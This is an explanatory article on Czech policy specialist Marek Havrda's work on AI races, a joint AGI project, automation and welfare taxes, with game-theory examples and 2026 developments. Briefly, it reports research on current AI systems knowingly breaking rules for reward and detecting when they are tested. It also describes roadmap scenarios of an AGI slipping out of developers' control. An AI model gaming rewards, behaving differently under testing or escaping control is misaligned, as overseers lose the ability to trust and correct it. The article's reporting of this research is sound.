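# Marek Havrda on AI governance, ethics and the social effects of AI

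## Who is Marek Havrda, and which writings on AI are Havrda's?

Marek Havrda is a Czech policy specialist who has written and spoken on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on work and society. From 2016 to 2021, Havrda led work on AI policy and social impacts at GoodAI, a private research company in Prague whose long-term goal was to develop artificial general intelligence. Havrda then became Deputy Minister for European Affairs in the Czech government. Havrda's main subjects are how to stop developers from racing to build powerful AI at the expense of safety, what governments should do as machines take over more work, and how to check whether an AI system is good for the people who live with it. Havrda did much of this work with others.

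Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and solve problems across most domains at least as well as people. Narrow AI handles defined, structured tasks, such as looking for a pattern in medical scans. In *The development of AI*, a 2018 GoodAI essay, Havrda and co-author Will Millership set a slightly higher standard for AGI. They expect it to outperform humans both at structured tasks and across a wide range of general problems, and to improve with practice as people do. They concede that scientists disagree about whether anyone can build such a system, but argue for planning anyway because governments might not keep up once change is under way.

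An AI race is a competition to build powerful AI first, which gives developers a reason to cut safety work. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, which will transform the world, so each team badly wants to win and will skimp on precautions if that helps. They work out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own level of precaution. More teams and more hostility between them can both make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

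### Impact assessment

Havrda came to AI from the social sciences. Prague Summit's *Marek Havrda*, a biography from Havrda's time as Deputy Minister, lists a doctorate in sociology (public and social policy) from Charles University in Prague and degrees in economics, international studies and public administration, but none in computer science. At the European Commission, Havrda supported impact assessments on health and consumer protection. ITAPA's *Marek Havrda*, a speaker profile, adds that Havrda helped the Commission use behavioural economics, the study of how people actually make choices, in drawing up policy. In 2014 Havrda joined the board that advises the Czech government on the likely effects of draft laws.

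A regulatory impact assessment is a study of a planned policy's likely costs, benefits and affected groups before adoption (ex ante), often followed by a check of its actual effects (ex post). In the ex ante part, officials identify the people the policy will affect and ask them what they expect from it. They estimate the costs and benefits for the country as a whole and for each group separately, because a policy that benefits the country overall can still leave some people worse off. They include environmental effects in these estimates.

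The ex post part is harder than it sounds. Unemployment may fall after a government brings in a retraining scheme, but it might have fallen anyway. Evaluators therefore need an estimate of what would have happened without the policy. Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, name the usual ways of getting one:

- A randomised trial gives the policy to some people or places by lot and withholds it from others.
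- A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group under the policy with the change over the same period in a group outside it.
- Matching pairs people under the policy with similar people outside it.
- Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below the cut-off for eligibility.

Havrda applied this training to AI. Havrda and Bogdana Rakova, who worked on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, reason that an AI system resembles a public policy because its effects may be far-reaching and complex, and may fall on people who never chose to use it. The tools governments already use to judge policies should therefore help with judging AI. The analogy suits a system that people are using now, since an evaluator can measure what happens to them. It is weaker for AGI. An official studying a new consumer rule can look at how earlier rules turned out, but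 nobody had deployed AGI when Havrda was writing, so forecasts of its effects had no earlier case to draw on. GoodAI therefore turned to scenarios.

### GoodAI and its interest in the subject

Marek Rosa, a programmer who had profited from Keen Software House's computer games, started GoodAI in January 2014 with $10 million. In *Report from the AI Race Avoidance Workshop*, Rosa (2017) writes that the team had 20 researchers working daily on AI that can improve itself. GoodAI also offered $5 million in prizes for the General AI Challenge, a public contest on problems in human-level AI, and founded the AI Roadmap Institute, which draws up and compares scenarios of the path to AGI.

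*Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017), the post on AI races that Havrda co-wrote, calls the institute independent, but it had close ties to GoodAI. Jan Feyereisl, one of the six authors, belonged to both organisations, and the institute held the workshop that led to the post at GoodAI's head office.

GoodAI, a small engineering company, employed Havrda to study social effects partly because of what it expected AGI to do. Afanasjeva and colleagues predict that the first AGI will be disruptive, that its abilities will grow exponentially, and that competitors will struggle to catch up with whoever has it. On that view, the behaviour of rivals, investors and governments creates the temptation to neglect safety, and better code in one laboratory will not remove it. They therefore call for help from economists, psychologists, game theorists and policy makers. Rosa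 (2017) likewise called it vital to bring safety to the top of the agenda. When Havrda left, GoodAI's *New Horizons* (2022) described the job as turning research on AI's long-term effects into policy, with researchers and developers working alongside people from the social sciences and humanities.

GoodAI also had something to gain. Afanasjeva and colleagues, including Havrda, are frank about a developer's interest when they write that openness about the race problem may reduce "regulation over-shooting and unreasonable political control that could hinder AI research". The company also credits Havrda's appearances at international meetings with strengthening its standing.

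None of this makes the arguments wrong, but it helps explain which questions they address. The 2017 post discusses how to keep a race to build AGI from crowding out safety, but not whether anyone should build AGI at all. If Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right that extra teams can add to the danger, then GoodAI, as one more team, was part of the problem it was paying people to study. Two years later, *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* (Havrda, 2019) shows the same leaning. It supports a joint global effort to build AGI, with incentives for private projects to join, and GoodAI was one of those projects.

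Some of the proposals, however, would have cost AI companies money or limited their freedom. Havrda and Millership suggest a higher value-added tax on production that relies heavily on AI, and a higher income tax on those who profit most from it. A European Commission report, *Humans and Societies in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, names Havrda and Rakova's paper as a possible inspiration for EU work on assessment. According to GoodAI's summary, the report calls for public bodies to have at least a share in creating the centres that test AI, because most businesses have potential conflicts of interest. GoodAI would have had little reason to publicise that passage if it wanted only light regulation.

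Havrda also had ties to government throughout these years. OECD's *Marek Havrda*, a profile from the time at GoodAI, lists the seat on the Czech impact assessment board and long-term leave from the European Commission. Havrda's writings show the influence of both GoodAI and government. Havrda takes the prospect of AGI as seriously as an AGI developer would, and tends to propose taxes, mandatory requirements, public services and assessments in response.

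### Deputy Minister from 2022

GoodAI announced Havrda's move to government on 3 February 2022. The Czech Republic was to take over the presidency of the Council of the European Union that July, which meant chairing negotiations between member states on EU laws. GoodAI expected Havrda to work on climate, environment and digital governance. A deputy minister speaks for a government, so statements from this period are weaker evidence of Havrda's personal views than signed essays are.

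The latest post in Havrda's public biographies is Deputy Minister, but the government has since changed. EUROPEUM's *Babiš as the master of foreign affairs* (November 2025) reported that the incoming Czech government of Andrej Babiš would move European policy directly under the prime minister, and that key appointments were still under negotiation. This does not establish whether Havrda stayed.

### The main texts

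Havrda's main writings on AI all date from the GoodAI years, before general-purpose chatbots came into wide use in late 2022. In order of date they are:

- *Avoiding the Precipice* (2017), by Olga Afanasjeva, Jan Feyereisl, Marek Havrda, Martin Holec, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Martin Poliak. A blog post on the results of a workshop about avoiding a race to AGI.
- *AI and work – a paradigm shift?* (2018), by Havrda and Will Millership, GoodAI's communications manager. An essay on automation and the future of the welfare state.
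- *Takeaways from the World Government Summit 2019* (February 2019), by Havrda alone. A report from a meeting on AI governance in Dubai, which partly passes on the conclusions of a group.
- *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (2020), by Havrda and Bogdana Rakova. A conference paper on checking AI ethics principles by measuring effects on people.
- *Artificial Intelligence's Role in Community Engagement within the Democratic Process* (2020), by Havrda alone. A short journal essay on AI as an aid to public debate, which GoodAI's *Springer article AI's role in community engagement within the democratic process* (2020) announced that November.

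The three joint texts list their authors alphabetically, so the order does not show who contributed most. This matters most for the 2017 post. Four of its six authors worked at GoodAI, while Ó hÉigeartaigh came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge and Holec from Masaryk University in Brno. Any of the six may have originated an idea in the post, and the safe reading is that Havrda endorsed it as a co-author. GoodAI's *AI Policy and Society*, an index of the company's policy posts, lists the post twice, under 6 September 2017 and 2 November. The workshop took place on 29 May.

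GoodAI published the essay on work under a second title, *The development of AI — need for a paradigm shift*. The company's reference list credits the essay to Havrda and Millership.

Havrda is the sole author of the Dubai report, but it also includes other people's views. Havrda was among 250 experts at the Global Governance of AI Roundtable, part of the World Government Summit, and chaired the roundtable's subcommittee on gradual economic and social changes due to AI. Havrda first sets out the main lessons of the whole roundtable, using "we need" throughout. These include calls for a joint AGI project and for the study of mid-term risks, Havrda's term for harms between immediate ones, such as privacy loss, and existential ones. It is fair to treat these as views that Havrda endorses, though others in Dubai may have voiced them first. Havrda then presents the subcommittee's conclusions,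 which belong to the group. One proposal, a tax on companies based on how much of their users' attention they take up, appears only as a measure that "was mentioned". Havrda explains the reasoning behind it with some sympathy, but does not claim to have invented it or say that the subcommittee adopted it.

Other GoodAI texts on the same themes are easy to mistake for Havrda's. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote the report on a second race workshop, in Tokyo, without Havrda. GoodAI's *AI compass towards well-being*, a post on AI scenarios and well-being, is close to Havrda's interests, but it is safer to attribute it to the company. GoodAI names Havrda, Afanasjeva, Millership and Rosa as the contributors to its research on long-term impacts. In such a small group, a shared phrase or idea is poor evidence of who wrote an unsigned page.

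Havrda also worked on documents from much larger organizations, including UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and a technical standard on well-being from the engineers' association IEEE. According to the Prague Summit biography, Havrda led the development of UNESCO's method for ethical impact assessment and co-wrote the IEEE standard. Those credits show where Havrda had influence, but they do not establish that Havrda wrote any particular sentence in the documents.

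Much of the remaining record consists of talks. According to GoodAI's *POLITICO AI Summit*, Havrda was to present the General AI Challenge round on solving the AI race at the 2018 summit. The following year, Havrda joined the summit's roundtable on the future of work and co-chaired its working group on AI ethics. In an abstract for a talk on AI and employment, printed in the ITAPA profile, Havrda invokes Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Havrda concludes that it is useful to discuss the possibilities early, while there is still a choice of strategies.

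The accessible record consists mostly of blog posts, talks, one conference paper and the short journal essay. There may also be interviews or signed articles in the Czech press. The blog posts are brief and exploratory. Afanasjeva and colleagues call their workshop "step 0", and Havrda and Millership write that each of their ideas would need to be worked out in detail and that most would need expert and public discussion.

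## How does Havrda think a dangerous race to AGI can be avoided?

Havrda has supported two kinds of remedy. The 2017 post, written with five others, is about getting rival developers to trust each other enough to keep up their safety work. In 2019 Havrda backed a more ambitious remedy, a joint international project to build AGI, along with agreements on sharing its benefits.

### The 2017 argument

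Afanasjeva and colleagues reason as follows:

1. The first AGI will improve fast enough to give its builder a decisive lead.
2. Developers who expect this will hurry to be first.
3. Safety work is "lengthy and tedious", so developers in a hurry may stop treating it as a priority.
4. A powerful AI that received too little safety work is more likely to cause a disaster.

The paper does not argue for step 1 at length. Step 2 can hold even if step 1 is false, because developers will hurry if they merely believe that first place is decisive. The belief itself is therefore worth changing. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, reporting on GoodAI's second workshop that October, write that "it needs to be okay to come second in the race".

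Bad intentions play little part in the argument. The authors assume that any sensible developer wants to avoid harming people, and that even a malicious one wants to avoid harming itself. A careful developer may still cut corners for fear that a less careful rival will win. They suggest several ways to ease that fear:

- Rivals start by cooperating where little is at stake, for example by developing talent together, and build up trust from there.
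- Researchers work on AI safety in the open.
- Anyone can get safety advice free and anonymously, through a kind of "AI safety helpline". A developer would not have to reveal its name or what it was building, so asking for help would not cost it its competitive edge.
- Alliances stay open to newcomers, who join gradually, beginning with issues that matter little to competition.

All of these are voluntary, which is their main weakness. Developers who learn to trust each other on small matters may not do so on large ones, and a developer that thinks it is about to build the first AGI has the most to gain from dropping out. Afanasjeva and colleagues concede that discussion may not be enough and that they still need "better and stronger incentives".

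They also had to deal with disagreement about when AGI will arrive. If researchers keep announcing that AGI is close, others may stop believing them and underestimate the danger when it is real. Their solution is to start with problems that matter on any timeline. One is interpretability, the study of how an AI system arrives at its outputs. It can help a bank check a lending model today and may help a laboratory check an AGI later. A company that expects AGI in ten years and one that expects it in two hundred can therefore work on interpretability together.

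More recent work supports this part of the post. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points to current AI systems that knowingly break rules to get a reward, and to others that can often tell when someone is testing them. Developers have to deal with both problems now, and both would be far more dangerous in a system much cleverer than people. But the problems of current AI only partly overlap with those of AGI. Removing bias from a hiring tool, for instance, probably reveals little about whether an AGI would let people switch it off.

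### How the race model works

For step 4, the post cites *Racing to the precipice*. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Suppose team A has capability 0.6 and chooses safety 0.8, while team B has capability 0.5 and chooses safety 0.6. A scores −0.2 and B scores −0.1. B wins, although it is less capable, and the probability of disaster is 0.4. It would have been 0.2 if A had won.

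A would then cut its safety to 0.69 to overtake B, B would respond by cutting its own, and so on. How far the teams cut safety depends on enmity (*e*), which ranges from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If both teams know these capabilities, B has to accept 0.1 less safety than A to draw level. Winning at that point is worth *s* − 0.1 to B, where *s* is A's safety, and letting A win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). B stops competing when these values are equal, at *s* = 0.1/*e*. If *e* is 1, A wins with a safety level of 0.1, and the probability of disaster is 0.9. If *e* is 0.5, the probability is 0.8, and if *e* is 0.1, A can take every precaution and still win. The race adds danger without changing the winner, because A would also have won if both teams had taken every precaution.

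Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then vary what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Bitter rivals, skill matters more (*e* = 1, µ = 2) | Milder rivals, skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
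| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes big risks if the runner-up is close behind. Compared with each team knowing only its own capability, publishing capabilities therefore raises the risk among bitter rivals and lowers it among milder ones.

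The highest score always wins in this model, so luck plays no part. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely, regardless of the size of the prize. Unless the race is highly decisive, public information is safer than private information in their version, because states that are far apart in capability learn that racing is pointless.

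Emery-Xu and colleagues give examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. In contrast, information intensified competition after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Americans learned that a close rival had moved ahead, and they made speed a priority.

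### Which kinds of openness help?

Afanasjeva and colleagues, including Havrda, call transparency an essential part of solving the race problem. This claim holds for safety research. In the model, a team loses as much speed as it gains in safety. If someone publishes a technique that lets teams give up less speed for the same safety, every team can be safer at the same score. The result about information does not contradict this, because it concerns knowledge of who is ahead.

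It does count against openness about capabilities, at least between close and hostile rivals. Bostrom makes much the same distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which the 2017 post also cites. He considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good, but thinks openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer, leaving the leader less time to pause and test a safety mechanism.

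The post acknowledges the difficulty, warning that some forms of cooperation "might seem intuitive" but reduce safety, and leaves the matter for further study. Its helpline fits the distinction best because it spreads safety knowledge without revealing anyone's progress. Developing talent jointly is riskier because engineers from rival companies would soon learn a good deal about each other's progress.

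Even the helpline could leak information, because asking how to contain a system with a particular ability suggests that such a system exists or soon will. Anonymity also prevents the advisers from checking whether a developer followed their advice. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that sharing capability information is more likely to help early in the race, when success is uncertain, than near the end.

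### A joint project and shared benefits

In a 2019 post, Havrda argued for preparing earlier and cooperating more closely. Havrda thought experts understood immediate and existential risks relatively well but knew too little about the mid-term risks between them. Havrda does not list these mid-term risks, though a later warning about AI reducing human autonomy seems to describe one. Technology moves faster than regulation, so governments need to identify in advance the points at which they may have to act. Acting on mid-term risks would also give governments practice at regulating AI before AGI arrived.

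Havrda then calls for a "CERN for AI" or a United AI. CERN is the European laboratory where many countries jointly fund and run particle physics experiments. A similar AGI project would bring the best researchers together under "the highest security possible". Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also recommend encouraging groups to merge, because extra teams usually add to the danger in their model.

Havrda's third proposal is to agree on how to distribute AGI's benefits, perhaps through a separate body representing governments, the public, non-governmental organisations and businesses. The model strongly supports this. A team that will share in the gains whoever wins has less reason to fear losing, which amounts to lower enmity. In the example above, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.1 removed the danger altogether. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study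 a related idea, a commitment by AI developers to share exceptionally large profits.

The promise has to be credible, but whoever controls the first AGI may be powerful enough to ignore earlier agreements. Rosa and colleagues had already listed this as an open question in 2017, and Havrda does not address it in his short post.

### GoodAI's roadmap and contest

United AI had appeared a few months earlier in GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018), which names no individual author. The roadmap describes three scenarios for an imaginary company, C1.

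In the first, C1 builds AGI while others are still racing. C1 grows anxious, deploys the system before making sure it is safe, and loses control of it. If the AGI improves itself too fast for the developers to keep up, humans no longer control the future. If it improves more slowly, C1 and others may have time to form a safety consortium and regain control.

The second scenario begins with developers who take safety seriously but keep most of their research private. They may learn to cooperate on small matters and eventually form United AI. If they keep working in secret instead, several AGIs could emerge and either fight for control or settle into an uneasy balance. C1 could also gain a monopoly, and the outcome would then depend on its intentions.

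In the third, narrow AI develops gradually into AGI. Companies can build trust in a consortium that regulates narrow AI, although developers working only on AGI might not join. The roadmap also considers mass automation and mentions a universal basic income.

GoodAI concludes that cooperation is one of the keys to avoiding disaster. Its scenarios illustrate that view more than they test it, since GoodAI chose the branches and gave them no probabilities. The hard part, as GoodAI recognizes, is finding the right incentives to cooperate at each stage.

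GoodAI had already asked the public for help with that through "Solving the AI Race", a round of its General AI Challenge that ran from January to May 2018. In *Solving the AI Race finalists*, Rosa (2018) reports 194 registrations from 41 countries, and 59 entries. According to GoodAI's *Round results*, the judges scored entries from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, acceptance (how likely the people involved were to agree), integrity (how ethical the idea was) and novelty.

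Three top entries won $3,000 each and three runners-up won $2,000 each. The results page appears to show a fourth top entry because it mistakenly lists David Klimek, a runner-up, there as well, with another winner's biography. The winning entries included a theory of international coordination, a proposal for self-regulation and a plan for a guild of AI engineers. The judges decided that none was a complete solution, and Rosa wanted the next round to test how robust the proposals were.

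### The argument in 2026

OpenAI set off the chatbot boom in late 2022, but by September 2026 its rival Anthropic was winning the race, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. So leading the race has not yet put a company out of its rivals' reach. This is only weak evidence against step 1, because that step concerns an AGI that rapidly improves itself. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents may already show the early stages of such self-improvement. They also report doubts that a lead would last, for example because rivals could steal the technology.

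Some experimental evidence supports steps 2 and 3. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move brought a larger immediate reward but raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying.

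Neither of the hypotheses registered in advance was supported. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and neither did players' attitudes to risk. Later analysis showed that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

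Some people accept step 1 but draw the opposite conclusion, that if the first AGI is decisive, a country should make sure to get it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They reject it because racing increases several risks and makes the opponent more likely to race, while the rewards of winning may be smaller than they seem. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might lose, that a race could lead to war with China, and that both countries could lose control of the technology. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. The disagreement depends mainly on how likely a hurried winner is to lose control of its own system. If that is unlikely, racing may look worthwhile to a country that distrusts its rival.

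Other researchers have looked for a pact that rivals would keep. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models one in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the prize is large, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is the right size. Because that gap can change, a pact that works at first might later fail.

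AI developers began to ask for limits in 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July for tools to slow AI if necessary. According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace on 12 September.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), followed with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and limits on how fast AI can build its own successors, such as a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps develop the next. He also wants the United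 States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

Like Afanasjeva and colleagues in 2017, Amodei hopes that companies will find their own reasons to be careful, and says that good safety practices attract recruits, which pushes competitors to copy them. But Amodei now wants laws as well, whereas Afanasjeva and colleagues relied on voluntary cooperation and worried about excessive regulation. Embedded evaluators also differ from an anonymous helpline because they would know which company they were advising and what it was building.

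VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in the Axios article *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself, for instance by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. The objection has some force, because if Karpf is right that Anthropic is ahead, a general slowdown might help it stay there. But the proposed rules would also bind Anthropic, and a company can gain from a rule that makes everyone safer. The details of the law, especially which companies it covered and who appointed the evaluators, would matter more than Amodei's motives.

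The 2017 post Havrda co-wrote focused mainly on trust between people who build AI and people who work on its safety. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) identifies the critical barrier to a pause as another lack of trust, the public's distrust of both the AI industry and the safety advocates who come from inside it.

### Objections to a single project

A "CERN for AI" would avoid some of these problems by replacing competitors with one project, but that project would hold enormous power. If it built the only AGI, nobody else could check its power. Bostrom, however, argues that a world with many independent holders of advanced technology is also dangerous if the technology makes attack easier than defence. Fewer holders might coordinate more easily, and many people could still have a say in what they did. Havrda's separate body for distributing benefits would help with fairness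 but would not settle who gives the AGI its instructions.

Secrecy is another difficulty. The tight security Havrda wants in 2019 is hard to reconcile with the open safety research of the 2017 post, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust. Bostrom suggests partial openness, in which outsiders help with safety work and supervise the project's plans and goals. The project could allow this without publishing its code.

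Verification may be the hardest problem. Members would need to know that nobody was secretly building a rival AGI, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Evaluators could monitor a laboratory that let them in but would not find one that a member had hidden.

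## What does Havrda expect automation to do to work, and what should governments do?

Automation could upset the economy long before anyone builds AGI. In their 2018 essay on work, Havrda and Millership discuss narrow AI first, then what AGI would add. They expect both to speed up changes that had already begun.

Havrda and Millership base their warning on the decline of US manufacturing, whose share of jobs fell from 38% in the 1950s to 8% by the time they wrote. They think the country as a whole coped well, but the old industrial regions of the "Rust Belt" did not, because people who lost factory jobs lacked the skills for other industries. They warn that AI could do much more harm, and that it would affect office workers too. They expect early effects on radiologists, accountants, lawyers, sports reporters, customer support staff and managers. They cite a forecast from the McKinsey Global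 Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, that 400 million to 800 million people could lose their jobs to automation by 2030.

### Super-labour and gig work

Havrda and Millership expect AI to strengthen both very large companies and very small ones. Large companies can deploy new technology at scale and outbid other employers for talent. Even GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, was reportedly struggling to recruit because Google and Facebook paid more. Cheap AI also lets individuals take on work that used to need a large staff.

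They call the work of such people "super-labour", meaning human work that adds very high value because AI augments it. In their example, three people create a new service and run everything from design to customer care, with AI doing most of the tasks and perhaps a few human freelancers helping. In 2018 that would have taken a medium-sized company. Under the EU's definition, such a company has at least 50 employees, so each of the three would be doing the work of about 17 people, less whatever the freelancers contributed. The humans would supply creativity, supervision and perseverance.

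Many of the people the three founders did not need to hire would have to earn a living some other way. One option is gig work, in which people do short jobs without a permanent employer. Havrda and Millership expect gig work to grow, but they also expect "AI-gig-bots" to keep displacing human gig workers.

All this would widen the gap between people who can use the technology and people who cannot. Havrda and Millership nevertheless care more about how much everyone gets in absolute terms than about relative inequality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 and its poorer half receives 30. If AI raised output to 200 and the poorer half received 40, they would consider that an improvement, because the poorer half could buy a third more even though its share had fallen from 30% to 20%.

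This is more convincing for food or medicine than for things in limited supply. With its income up from 70 to 160, the richer half can outbid the poorer half for housing. It can also buy political influence and use it to keep more of future output. Havrda and Millership seem to see the danger, because they end by warning that unprecedented inequality could disrupt the social order. So relative inequality matters even on their view, at least as a threat to everyone's absolute share.

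### A new welfare state

Havrda and Millership think governments will have to overhaul the welfare state. They point out that the modern welfare state began as a response to the misery industrialisation caused, and that friendly societies, trade unions, insurers and churches ran many of the earliest schemes. They expect non-state providers to take on a larger role again, mainly because such providers can adapt faster.

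The overhaul would also create jobs. If robots deliver food and drugs in hospitals and AI handles the paperwork, carers will have more time for people. Talking to the elderly, reading to children and organising community activities could become paid work. More traditional public projects, such as parks, would employ others.

To pay for this work, Havrda and Millership suggest a higher income tax on those who profit most from AI. It could fund subsidised vouchers or a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. People would then buy some of the services themselves. A voucher valid only for care creates demand for carers, whereas people can spend a UBI on anything, including services that AI provides. A UBI therefore protects incomes better than it protects jobs. It is also expensive. Paying 8 million adults €500 a month, for example, would cost €48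 billion a year.

Another possibility is to give people a share in the businesses that profit from AI. Companies could make grants, or people could invest through cooperatives and special funds that paid an income similar to a UBI. People without savings cannot buy shares, however, and Havrda and Millership do not say who would give them some.

They think that in the longer term, a state with AGI and natural resources might provide for its citizens without taxing them. A government that did not need its citizens' taxes would have less reason to listen to them. As with international agreements on sharing AGI's benefits, people would have to trust whoever controlled the technology to keep paying.

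Until then, people will need help to change jobs. Havrda and Millership propose new types of flexicurity, a system that lets employers hire and fire fairly easily but gives workers income support and help with finding work. They also warn against training people for jobs that will soon disappear. AI was already automating simple coding in 2018, but they expected people to keep repairing bicycles for a while because automating that work would not be profitable. They want schools to offer more learning by doing, which they think people do better than narrow AI, and to pay more attention to social and emotional skills. Even if machines learn to understand feelings, customers may prefer a human, at least if they can afford to pay extra.

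Havrda and Millership return several times to international competitiveness. A country that taxes AI heavily to pay for a UBI may lose companies to other countries or sales to foreign rivals. They say productivity must stay competitive but don't explain how to achieve that. Their value-added tax (VAT) proposal is useful for examining the problem because it is their most specific idea.

### Would a higher VAT rate protect jobs?

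VAT is a sales tax that businesses collect and consumers ultimately pay. Havrda and Millership hope that a higher rate for AI-intensive production would replace some of the revenue governments now get from taxing labour, and encourage companies to keep people employed while the economy adjusts.

In an invented example, labour-intensive production is taxed at 15% and AI-intensive production at 25%. A labour-intensive firm that charges 100 before tax has a final price of 115. An AI-intensive rival must charge 92 before tax to match it, because 92 × 1.25 = 115. If both firms start at 100 before tax, the tax keeps the labour-intensive firm cheaper until AI cuts its rival's pre-tax price by 8%. If that price falls by 4% a year, this takes about two years.

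The two aims also conflict. At the matching price, the government collects 23 on each sale by the AI-intensive firm and 15 on each sale by the other. It therefore raises the most money if AI-intensive firms keep selling, even though it would save the most jobs if they stopped.

The way VAT works would weaken the effect further. Most business customers can reclaim the VAT they pay, so a company choosing between a human translator and an AI service would compare the prices before tax. Shops reclaim it too. Suppose an automated factory sells a chair to a shop for 50 plus 12.5 in VAT, and the shop, which employs many people, sells it for 100 plus 15. The shop deducts the 12.5 it has paid and sends the government 2.5. The total tax is 15, the same as if a carpenter had made the chair. To tax the automation, officials would have to trace how much AI went into every product on sale.

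Countries normally charge no VAT on exports and let exporters reclaim the VAT on their supplies. The higher rate would therefore not put AI-intensive companies at a disadvantage abroad, which answers part of the worry about competitiveness. But it would also not protect workers who make goods for export, and the Czech Republic, for example, exports much of what it produces. Countries do charge VAT on imports, at the buyer's local rate, so customs officials would need to know how a foreign factory had made its goods.

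The proposal also faces legal obstacles. EU law does not allow different VAT rates on similar products that compete with each other, and world trade rules forbid taxing imported goods more heavily than like domestic ones. Judges mostly compare products' characteristics and uses, and a chair made by a robot may be identical to one made by a carpenter. Different rates are easier to defend for services, since a customer may not regard an hour with a chatbot as equivalent to an hour with a therapist. But the EU also restricts reduced rates to listed categories, so the proposal would probably need a change in EU law.

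A government could instead lower the VAT rate for whole categories of labour-intensive work. The EU already permits this for hairdressing and bicycle repairs, but AI hardly threatens those jobs.

### The Dubai proposals

The subcommittee that Havrda chaired in Dubai in 2019 looked for rules outside the labour market that could ease the transition. One such rule would require a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in an automated service or supervises it, as a consumer safety measure in areas such as interpersonal services. Unlike a higher VAT rate, this would protect some jobs however cheap AI became.

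How many jobs such a rule protected would depend on its wording. Requiring a person to be with each patient would keep many carers in work, while requiring a person to approve an AI's decisions might keep only one employee to approve them all. The safety argument also fails wherever AI makes fewer mistakes than people.

Another idea discussed was a tax on attention, which would charge companies for the time users spend on their products. People are awake for about 16 hours a day, so their attention is scarce, and a company that had to pay for it would try to offer more value per hour. The hope was that companies would do this by employing more people as well as using more technology.

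If the tax were €0.10 an hour, an app that earned €0.15 an hour from advertising would lose two-thirds of its revenue, while an online language school and a gambling site that each earned €20 an hour would lose only 0.5%. The tax favours services with high revenue per hour, which is only a rough guide to what users gain. Somebody would also have to record how long people spent on each service, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger privacy requirements that Havrda mentions in the report on Dubai.

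The subcommittee also discussed letting companies deduct investments from their taxable profits immediately, instead of over many years, if their planning included a clearly defined "people plan". Suppose a machine costs €100,000, the tax on profits is 20%, and the normal rules spread the deduction over five years. The company saves €4,000 in tax each year under the normal rules, or €20,000 in the first year with immediate deduction. The total is the same, but having the money sooner is worth about €1,800 at 5% interest.

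This makes machines cheaper relative to workers, which is odd for a measure meant to help people through automation. Supporters could reply that companies already deduct wages immediately, so the change merely treats machines the same way, and that companies that invest may grow and hire. Both points are reasonable, but a company undecided between a machine and a worker would have a new reason to choose the machine.

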